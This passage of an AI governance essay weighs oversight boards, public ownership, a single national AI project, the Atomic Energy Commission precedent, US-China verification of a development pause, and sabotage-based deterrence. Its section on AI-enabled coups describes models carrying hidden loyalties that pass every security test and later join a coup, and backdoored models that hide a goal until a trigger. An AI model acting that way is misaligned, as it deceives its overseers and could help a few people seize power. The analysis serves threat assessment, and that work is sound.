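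Outside critics have focused more on the Board's limited powers. In 2020 Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar who studies online speech, complained that the Board's rules prevented it from reviewing many of Facebook's most important decisions. At first, users could appeal only when Facebook removed a post, not when it left one up. A group of academics and campaigners who called themselves the Real Facebook Oversight Board dismissed the official board as a way for the company to avoid real regulation.

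The Board also depends on Meta for information. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the extent of a programme that gave millions of prominent users special treatment under Facebook's rules. The Board then said the company had not been fully forthcoming with it about the programme. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The Board had no power to stop these changes, though it later criticised the company for announcing them hastily.

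Meta can accept its Oversight Board's binding rulings on individual posts because each one costs it almost nothing. An equivalent board at an AI lab would be able to block the release of a model, which could cost the lab billions of dollars. A lab that created such a board voluntarily would have a strong reason to limit the board's powers or abolish it just before an important decision. A law could prevent that, but the board would then depend partly on the government.

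The founding member accepts that reviewing cases only after harm has occurred would be too slow for AI. The essay recommends that an AI board have binding powers, the resources to anticipate risks and members the company does not choose. An industry-wide fund could pay for it, much as Gujarat's central fund paid the pollution auditors. If the labs together earned $100 billion a year, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million, about what Obernolte thinks the government's testing centre needs.

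Making overseers independent of both companies and governments can also make them harder to hold accountable. The essay calls for overseers who are "answerable only to the public interest", but it gives the public no way to remove them. Its proposal to have several bodies watch each other would help only if at least one of them could force a lab to hand over evidence. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would have that power from the start, but Meta's Board has never had it.

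## Public ownership and single national projects

A state that owned an AI lab would not have to ask it for evidence. Dario Amodei has some sympathy for public ownership. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, an interview from September 2026, he called it "very strange" that a private company was building this technology and agreed with people who ask why the government isn't doing it. But he didn't want to hand it to Washington, because he feared that one government could abuse it "just as easily as a single company could". He preferred some kind of joint governance by several elected governments. He also said that the government and the public need "to have a stake" (transcribed in Rupar, 2026), but he was explaining his support for regulation, not proposing that they own shares.

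### What an owner could do that a regulator could not

With the right law, a regulator could see nearly everything an owner sees. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would let the Energy Department demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not release its system and would be fined at least $1 million a day.

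The bill is better known for mentioning nationalisation. It would have officials draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", if such systems seemed likely to arise, but it would not itself nationalise anything. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, from MIRI, a research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, praises the senators for keeping that option open. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, from the libertarian magazine Reason, describes the wording as ominous.

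An owner's main advantage over a regulator is that it can overrule decisions that break no rule. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would need evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk to halt a model. An owner could cancel a large training run because safety research had fallen behind, or dismiss a chief executive who disagreed. How much of this power the state would gain depends on the kind of ownership.

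| Form of control | What the state could see that a strong regulator could not | What it could stop that a regulator could not |
|---|---|---|
| Minority shareholding | Very little | Nothing on its own |
| Board seats or a veto | Plans and budgets while executives are still arguing about them | Lawful decisions that the veto covers, such as a larger training run |
| Full nationalisation | Everything the company knows | Any of the company's work |
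| One state-run project | Everything the country's frontier researchers know | All frontier development in the country, if private work is illegal |

### Altman's 5%

In the summer of 2026, Sam Altman suggested giving the US government 5% of OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reports that he wanted every leading American lab to put the same share into a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 for each American. No other lab had indicated it would join. In October, as VandeHei and Allen report, Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund instead, and Elon Musk promised every American child a share in SpaceX.

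These plans would distribute money but hardly any control. When the government took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it got no board seat or special right to information, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A 5% stake in OpenAI could be slightly more useful because it would be large enough for the government to sue over the company's public-benefit duty, though courts give directors a lot of discretion.

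Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) warns that a shareholding would give the government a vested interest when it decided whether to limit a release. It would, but the government already has such an interest because it taxes companies' taxable profits at 21%. If the labs become very profitable, the Treasury will gain more from that tax than from a 5% stake. However, share prices react to a decision faster than tax receipts do. If blocking a model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the fund holding the stake would lose about $4 billion, and the official responsible would know by the next morning.

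Spreading the fund across all the labs would remove any reason to favour one of them. But the fund would still lose money from anything that slowed them all, including a coordinated slowdown.

The government could already influence model releases without owning shares. Six days before news of the talks broke, OpenAI had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like an attempt to win the administration's favour. The timing is consistent with that view, although Altman had first raised the idea in early 2025.

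### Votes and vetoes

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each company with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales. His bill, which his Senate office announced in June 2026 in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, would impose a one-time tax on these companies, payable in shares. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares to block harmful decisions. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also proposed equal representation on company boards.

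The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, points out that companies would have to pay in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would need to issue another 100 to give the public half. If it issued only 50, the public would own a third, and the existing owners could outvote the public. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the new shares must include each class of share in the same proportion as the existing ones, so the founders of Meta and Alphabet apparently could not keep the shares with extra votes to themselves.

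The commission would be more independent than a cabinet secretary. The president would nominate its members from a list Congress provides, no more than four could belong to one party, and one would be an expert in AI safety. But its members would also have to look after workers, competition, the environment and the fund's solvency, and the fund would owe the public a large dividend.

Sanders expects the fund to pay out 5% of its value a year, which is $350 billion if it is worth $7 trillion. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) explains that the fund could not sell its shares, so this money would have to come from the companies' dividends. Since the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay all their shareholders about $700 billion a year. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* notes that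 OpenAI and Anthropic were still making losses. A commissioner who voted to delay a profitable model would therefore put at risk a payment of about $1,000 to every American.

A government can also get a veto without owning half of a company. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government received a "golden share" that lets the president block plant closures and certain other decisions. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, reportedly after officials threatened to use the veto. A similar share in an AI lab could give the government a veto over training runs above a certain size without giving it dividends to protect. But the steel case suggests that a president might use it to save jobs in an important state as readily as to prevent a disaster.

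### Confiscation

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the national security journalist Ackerman (2026) goes much further than Sanders. He argues that people outside the labs can't tell whether the companies are building something that could kill everyone or merely committing fraud, and he doesn't want a few rich men to control it in either case. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, so he clarified in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He sees this as a matter of sovereignty and suggests using the Defense Production Act, which Pete Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic.

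That law would probably not be enough. It lets the president require companies to fill the government's orders before other customers', but its original power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War. Congress would therefore have to pass a new law, and the Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. At their 2026 valuations, OpenAI and Anthropic alone would cost more than $1.7 trillion, about a third of what the federal government collects in a year.

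The government also couldn't make the staff stay. Researchers who objected to working for the state could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's employees did when its board dismissed Sam Altman.

Ackerman worries that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, but nationalising them, as he proposes, would make them part of it. Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms at least led to a public argument about what the military should be allowed to do. If the head of a nationalised lab had refused, the president could have dismissed them, and the dispute might have remained classified.

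### One project instead of several

Nationalising one lab would leave its competitors racing. Some people therefore want to combine all frontier development in the United States, or in the West, into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines the arguments for and against. (Forethought has also sketched an international project shared by several states.)

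A single project would have no domestic rival to beat. In Gan's model, merging three American labs would cut the hurdle for each extra month of delay from about 8.3% to 0.25%, just as a common rule would. But if an equally capable Chinese project were also racing, the hurdle would be 2 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 0.5, or about 4.3%, so the merger would remove only about half of the pressure.

Supporters also argue that each extra project is another chance to build a system nobody can control. If four projects each had an independent 10% chance of doing so, there would be a 34% chance that at least one did. The real increase over a single project would be smaller, because labs use similar methods and are likely to make the same mistakes.

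A single project might also be more secure, because it would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, which Anthropic says it needs to keep states from stealing its model weights. But it would also be a more valuable target, and rivals might attack it earlier and harder. Governments also lose secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project, gave its designs to the Soviet Union. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA, and North Korean hackers soon used one of them in the worldwide WannaCry attack. Forethought can't tell whether a single project would make theft more or less likely, and points out that the government could help several labs protect themselves.

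The effect on China is just as uncertain. Combining the labs' computing power might lengthen the American lead and give the project time to pause at a dangerous point. Or it might prompt China to merge its own labs, try harder to steal the weights, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A president who had justified the project by the need to beat China would also find it politically difficult to stop. That objection looks stronger now than it did in 2024, because Trump has since cited the need to beat China in rejecting a slowdown, even without a national project to defend.

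Competition between labs has some safety benefits that merging them would remove. Labs can test each other's models for faults and publish the results, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Customers can choose a safer product if they can recognise one. With a single project, few people outside it would have the skill to notice wrongdoing, and its leaders would work closely with one president.

Forethought suggests limiting the project to training basic models and testing their safety. The project would have to share models almost as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would spread the benefits and keep some expertise outside the government. But officials could later reverse the sharing policy, whereas a competing lab has to sell good models to survive.

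Forethought's best guess is that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it stresses how uncertain this is. The conclusion depends heavily on whether concentrated power is a greater danger than AI that pursues the wrong goals. Forethought puts the chance of disaster from such AI below 10%, which it acknowledges is lower than many estimates. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher could accept the rest of its analysis and still prefer a single project, provided it really would go more slowly.

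### How AI could help someone seize power

Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom could refuse an order. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns against concentrated control of AI because systems that could replace these people might obey a single leader without hesitation.

A leader could also keep that obedience secret. A chief executive might tell AI engineers to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to the models they helped build. Years later, military robots running those later models could pass every security test and then take part in a coup. Even without robots, a few people with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack military systems. They might not need to control the whole military, since coups have succeeded with just a few battalions.

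Researchers have built small models that hide a goal until a particular signal appears, but nobody has shown that a hidden loyalty could survive several generations of training and testing. The argument also assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and hacking. Such AI seemed further off in April 2025 than it does now that OpenAI has rated one of its models Critical for cyberattacks.

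Private ownership does not remove this risk. Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the people most likely to create secret loyalties. But the risk is considerably higher if one project is far ahead of the rest. A national project would also bring the president, who already commands the armed forces, much closer to the people who train the models.

Forethought advises governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers and to make sure that nobody can control enough of it to stage a coup. It advises against a central project unless other dangers make one necessary. Using several suppliers protects well against a hidden loyalty in one company's model, but less well against a government that wants obedience, since it can switch suppliers, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Anthropic with OpenAI.

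### The Atomic Energy Commission

R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control or even public ownership. Congress agreed to such calls for atomic energy, passing a 1946 law that gave the government a virtual monopoly and put five commissioners in charge (Walker, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, 2000).

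Although the monopoly ended competition at home, officials still felt they were in a race. In 1953 Thomas Murray, one of the commissioners, warned of a "nuclear power race" that could draw other countries towards the Soviet Union. The next year Congress allowed private companies to build reactors. The commission now had to make weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from it. Walker, the official historian of the agency that later took over the commission's safety work, considers these jobs incompatible in many respects.

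The US Atomic Energy Commission's weapons plants are the closest precedent for a secret state-run AI project. In December 1949, the Hanford plant in Washington state deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air in an experiment on detecting Soviet plutonium production. People living nearby learned of it in 1986. The commission owned the plant, ran the experiment and decided what the public could know, so no outsider could object.

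The commission's civilian work was more open, but officials worried about discouraging investors. Willard Libby, another commissioner, said in 1955 that the "great hazard" was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the new industry. In January 1956 a group of power companies asked to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The commission's outside safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure the reactor would not endanger the public. The commission granted a construction permit anyway. It had promised Congress quick results, and it reasoned that it could settle the remaining questions before the reactor started up.

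In October 1966 some of that reactor's fuel melted after a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant. No dangerous amount of radiation escaped. By then Congress had required the advisers to publish their reports, which was an improvement. But an overseer that shares an agency's ambitions does little to check them, and the congressional committee that supervised the commission also wanted faster development. Some of its Democrats had tried to make the government build six reactors of its own.

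The conflict also affected research. In the late 1960s Milton Shaw, the official in charge of reactor development, favoured work on advanced designs over safety research on the ordinary reactors that companies were already building. In small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency cooling water failed to reach the model core, which cast doubt on the emergency cooling of those reactors. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's specialists said they doubted its safety rules.

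By 1974, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies for promotion and safety, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Supporters had good reason to agree, since the public no longer believed assurances from an agency that also promoted nuclear power. President Ford signed the law separating the two roles that October. The NRC took over regulation in January 1975, and the agency that inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's other work became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would put that department, which still makes nuclear weapons and promotes new technology, in charge of testing advanced AI.

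The commission's record was not catastrophic, since no accident at a licensed American power plant is known to have killed a member of the public with radiation. It failed mainly because of its incentives. It had excellent scientists and complete authority but kept finding reasons to go ahead.

Public ownership can work better with a separate regulator. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, runs nuclear plants under the supervision of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1985 it shut down all five of its working reactors because of safety problems, and the NRC did not let any of them restart until 1988. A state-owned AI lab would need an outside regulator with similar power, but the president could still pressure both. In 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who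 said he was given no cause.

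## Agreements and verification between rival states

Even a state-owned lab under a strict regulator would have rivals abroad. The American and Chinese governments might each accept slower progress if they were sure the other had slowed down too, but neither can see inside the other's data centres. An agreement between them would therefore need verification, a way for each side to check independently that the other is keeping its promises.

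### The temptation to cheat

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the model of racing labs to two countries considering a pause in frontier development. In the example, each country values survival at 1 point and sole control of advanced AI at another 4, which the two would split evenly in an open race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Development subtracts 0.8 points and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each can expect 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 points.

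| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 for each | 0.6 for the country, 3.2 for the rival |
| Country advances | 3.2 for the country, 0.6 for the rival | 1.0 for each |

Whatever the rival does, a country scores more by advancing. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5.

Now suppose that inspectors have a probability p of discovering a secret advance early enough for the other country to restart its own programme. A cheat gets 1.0 if they catch it and 3.2 if they don't. Keeping the agreement pays when

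2.5 ≥ 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p),

which means p must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

The 32% threshold for detection is fairly low because a government that cheats risks 1.5 points to gain 0.7, but it depends heavily on the stakes. A government that valued a successful breakout at 10 points would keep the agreement only if detection were at least 83% likely. A 32% chance of detection also deters only a government that calculates this way, and one that cheated regardless would succeed about two times in three.

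If Katzke and Futerman are right that a state should prefer mutual restraint to winning alone, neither side would be tempted to cheat, and monitoring would only have to reassure each side that the other was also showing restraint.

### Why an agreement could run out of time

A country that discovers a rival cheating on a pause has to restart its own development before the rival overtakes it. Gan finds that this gets harder the longer the pause lasts, because computing power keeps growing and a secret programme that starts later has more of it. In Gan's example, a rival six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, if it started cheating when the pause began. It would need 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two, even though neither country's models had improved in the meantime.

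Monitoring has to get faster as computing power grows, and after about 19 months it costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, whereas a two-month delay in restarting shortens it to 11. A treaty that also capped the number of chips should give both sides more time, because it would limit the growth in computing power.

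Closely matched rivals have less time to respond. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too soon for an agreement given the example's monitoring costs. An agreement may therefore be easier while China still has much less computing power than the United States, but that is also when American officials are most tempted to think they can win.

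The threat to restart must also be credible. In a version where an open race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat would not be credible for the first six months, until safety research had made racing less dangerous. All these numbers are illustrative. The cost of monitoring also includes only resources, not the secrets inspectors might learn, which may matter more to a government.

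### Six ways of checking

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend using several largely independent verification methods, so that a cheating state would have to defeat all of them. For example, two independent methods that each had a 20% chance of catching a cheating state would together have a 36% chance, enough to deter cheating in Gan's example.

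| Method | What it could detect | Readiness | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | New chips that go missing or leave an agreed area | Owners of most chips are known; location checks are at an early stage | Who owns how many chips, and roughly where |
| Satellite images | Large undeclared data centres | In use now | Little that rivals can't already see |
| Inspecting data centres | Chips added to or removed from known sites | Gate checks possible within two years | Layout, capacity and security |
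| Recording computation | Forbidden training on declared chips | Laboratory tests and pilots; secure chips are years away | Power use at least; model weights and code if badly designed |
| Intelligence gathering | Secret projects, through their staff, money and messages | In use now, with uncertain results | Anything spies happen to find |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Orders to cheat, and research that needs few chips | Possible now, with uncertain results | Whatever witnesses reveal, unless rules limit it |

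### Finding chips and hidden data centres

New chips are fairly easy to count because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Existing chips are harder to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but around a million would still be unaccounted for.

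Inspectors could check a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem nearer, unless someone has copied the chip's secret key to another device. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100 and says that Nvidia is developing its own version. In March 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill to require location checks on exported chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that the method is typically precise only to the level of a country, so it need not reveal much.

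Satellite images can reveal data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on such a small building. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Smaller sites are harder to identify because one with 1,000 H100s has the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

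Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out undiscovered sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s if a state was actively hiding them. At typical efficiency, 10,000 H100s could match the largest Chinese training runs so far in about two months. Yet *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would put clusters of more than 16 H100s under monitoring. Inspectors could apply that rule to chips they knew about, but would have little chance of finding unknown ones from outside.

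### Inside a declared data centre

Arms control has good precedents for watching a known site. From 1988, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that similar checks on chips entering and leaving data centres would take less than two years to prepare. Security cameras could also show whether anyone had moved or modified the chips.

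Inspectors would still need to know what the chips were doing. The draft treaty would let its technical body limit the speed of connections between chips. Chips with slow connections can still run a model that answers users' questions, but training a large model requires them to exchange huge amounts of data.

Governments may resist even a few inspections. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not reliably tell small underground tests from earthquakes. That summer the two governments, with Britain, banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, and left underground testing legal. An AI agreement might start the same way, with a limit on very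 large training runs.

### Recording what chips compute

A chip that counted its own operations and reported them securely would be the most direct check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are also the least mature. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and a hostile owner could probably tamper with them. A secure version might take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough.

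Sensors outside the chip could be ready sooner. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A program trained on recordings of permitted work flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training between periods of ordinary use, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

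These results are impressive, but the model had only 168 million parameters. If the false alarm rate stayed the same and inspectors watched each chip separately, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. An operator could also secretly train a model while inspectors were recording the permitted work, and the monitor could then miss later training without any sign that it was failing. Inspectors would therefore have to control that initial recording closely.

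Another approach records the data passing in and out of a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that turns this traffic into "hashes", short codes that change if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would hold the codes without reading the traffic, and could later ask the operator to show that the work it declared produces matching codes. The design is still schematic, and both countries would have to trust the device that makes the codes.

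Cryptography might reduce the secrecy problem further. An essay in Lawfare explains how one party can run an agreed test on private data and prove the result without revealing the data. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes a pilot that reruns declared work on a rack of H200 chips. It also describes a project at the start-up Lucid Computing in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. Amodo sells such expertise and hosted Kimpson's chip, so its optimism needs outside confirmation. IFP, an American think tank, wants government and industry to build a fully verifiable data centre.

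Estimates of how long states would need before they could verify an agreement vary with the rule inspectors have to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that, with serious effort, states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years. That seems plausible for large, declared sites, but such verification would not help much against a state that had already hidden its chips.

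### Spies, witnesses and research on a few chips

Some banned research would need very few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers discovered about half the improvements in methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could find every cluster that small. But perhaps only tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, so investigators could monitor them instead.

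Intelligence agencies already monitor rival states' compliance without anyone's permission, and treaties from SALT I to New START barred the parties from interfering with one another's monitoring. But spying is hard to limit to checking compliance, because an agent who can find out whether a lab is cheating can probably also steal its methods.

Whistleblowers could report narrower information, and Scher suggests offering them money and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Even one defector can reveal the scale of a secret weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which did not provide for inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments understood how large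 it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989.

An essay published by NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. In the essay's account, American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. Chinese engineers do face a much greater risk than American ones if they speak out. But democracies can also hide programmes, as the United States did with the NSA's collection of phone records. The danger of cheating is a good reason to reject an agreement based on trust, but a much weaker reason to reject one with inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with substantial preparation, verifying AI agreements need not pose harder problems than those nuclear negotiators solved.

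### Four models for an institution

Somebody would have to run the inspections and judge the results. The proposals borrow from existing bodies that do quite different jobs.

| Model | Its job in AI | Could it stop a dangerous project? | Who would control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspect chips and data centres | Only by reporting it to governments | A board of member states |
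| CERN, the European physics laboratory | Do research that members share | Only its own | Member states, with one vote each |
| Intelsat, the satellite enterprise | Build and sell frontier AI jointly | Its own, and others if members banned them at home | Members, with votes that depend on investment |
| A scientific panel | Assess the evidence on risks | No | Scientists whom governments appoint |

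The IAEA has the most relevant experience, but it mainly inspects states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the recognised nuclear powers accept much lighter checks. An AI agency, by contrast, would have to start with the most powerful states, the United States and China. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites. The IAEA later gained wider powers, but only in countries that accepted them. Researchers at the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala (2026) compared 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties and suggested combining three layers of inspection for AI.

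CERN publishes its results, which works well for particle physics, but an AI laboratory that did the same could spread dangerous methods. CERN also has no commercial rivals, while a shared AI laboratory would become one more competitor unless its members restrained their own companies. The CERN model therefore suits safety research better than frontier development.

Intelsat, a satellite consortium founded in 1964, gave the leading country a reason to share. The American partner at first held 61% of the enterprise, and a later agreement limited any member to 40% of the votes. Forethought has suggested Intelsat as a model for an international AI project. Weighted votes could make such a project acceptable to Washington. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own system, so an American-led AI project might unite allies without ending the race with China.

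### The Baruch Plan

Governments tried once before to put a dangerous technology under international control while only one country had it. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a plan to the UN for an international authority that would own or control the most dangerous nuclear activities, from mining uranium to producing bomb-grade fuel. The authority would inspect every country, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator.

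Under the American proposal, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only after the controls were working. As Moscow saw it, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory and give up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. If the process then broke down, the United States would be the only country with the bomb and would know where Soviet industry was located. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy the weapons and then work out the controls. The United States would then have had to disarm before it could check whether anyone was cheating.

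The veto was just as difficult. The Americans thought a violator who could block its own punishment had little to fear. The Soviet Union expected to lose most votes in a UN where America's friends had a majority. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949. Stalin was already building a bomb when the plan was proposed and might have refused any plan, so better drafting might not have saved this one.

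An AI agreement could repeat both mistakes. If the United States kept its lead and its unreleased models while China opened its data centres, China would have the same reasons to refuse that the Soviet Union had. Small simultaneous steps would expose each side less. Both countries could declare their largest data centres on the same day, let inspectors into one each, and pause AI development only after those checks had worked.

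The veto matters less if the penalty is the one in Gan's example, where a country that discovers cheating resumes development, because no country needs the Security Council's permission to do that. But each government would then judge the evidence for itself, and a false alarm could restart the race.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

American and Chinese leaders are far from negotiating such steps. During Xi Jinping's visit in September, the two governments agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits, hold another round of talks in November, and open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to The Business Times' *China, US agree to AI dialogue, tariff cuts*. Officials had already discussed early warnings of potential threats at talks in New York, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

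The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company by accident, Washington would need a quick way to explain that it had not ordered an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks what counts as an "incident" and who will be at each end of the line. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, similarly noted that most governments have no AI department to call. ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead* reports that he also said advanced chips were not part of the talks.

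Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned before the summit that responsibility for frontier AI was scattered across agencies in both the United States and China. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force may give Beijing a clearer counterpart.

Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Shared tests would be useful in any later agreement. But the Commerce Department had issued its new rule on renting chips abroad three days earlier, and the meeting produced no major breakthrough. The Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty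 "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The present talks involve no limits or inspections, so neither government has to give up much. That makes them easy to start, but it is little evidence of whether either government would accept a pause. The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, nine years before the first treaty limiting their strategic weapons.

### The UN, the summits and the national institutes

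Larger international bodies have produced evidence and declarations but no binding limits. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and one other country voted against. The panel can summarise research but has no power to inspect labs.

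The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi focused more on economic opportunity. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration in 2025. In New Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The summits' most useful product is probably the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

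National AI testing bodies formed a network in November 2024, with ten founding members including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU. They run joint tests and compare methods, which any inspection agency would need. China is not a member, so the network can't yet develop tests that both China and the United States trust.

### Deterrence by sabotage

If states can't agree to limit AI development, they might threaten to stop each other. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed this in "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage its AI projects, first by spying and covert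 hacking, then by open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing its data centres.

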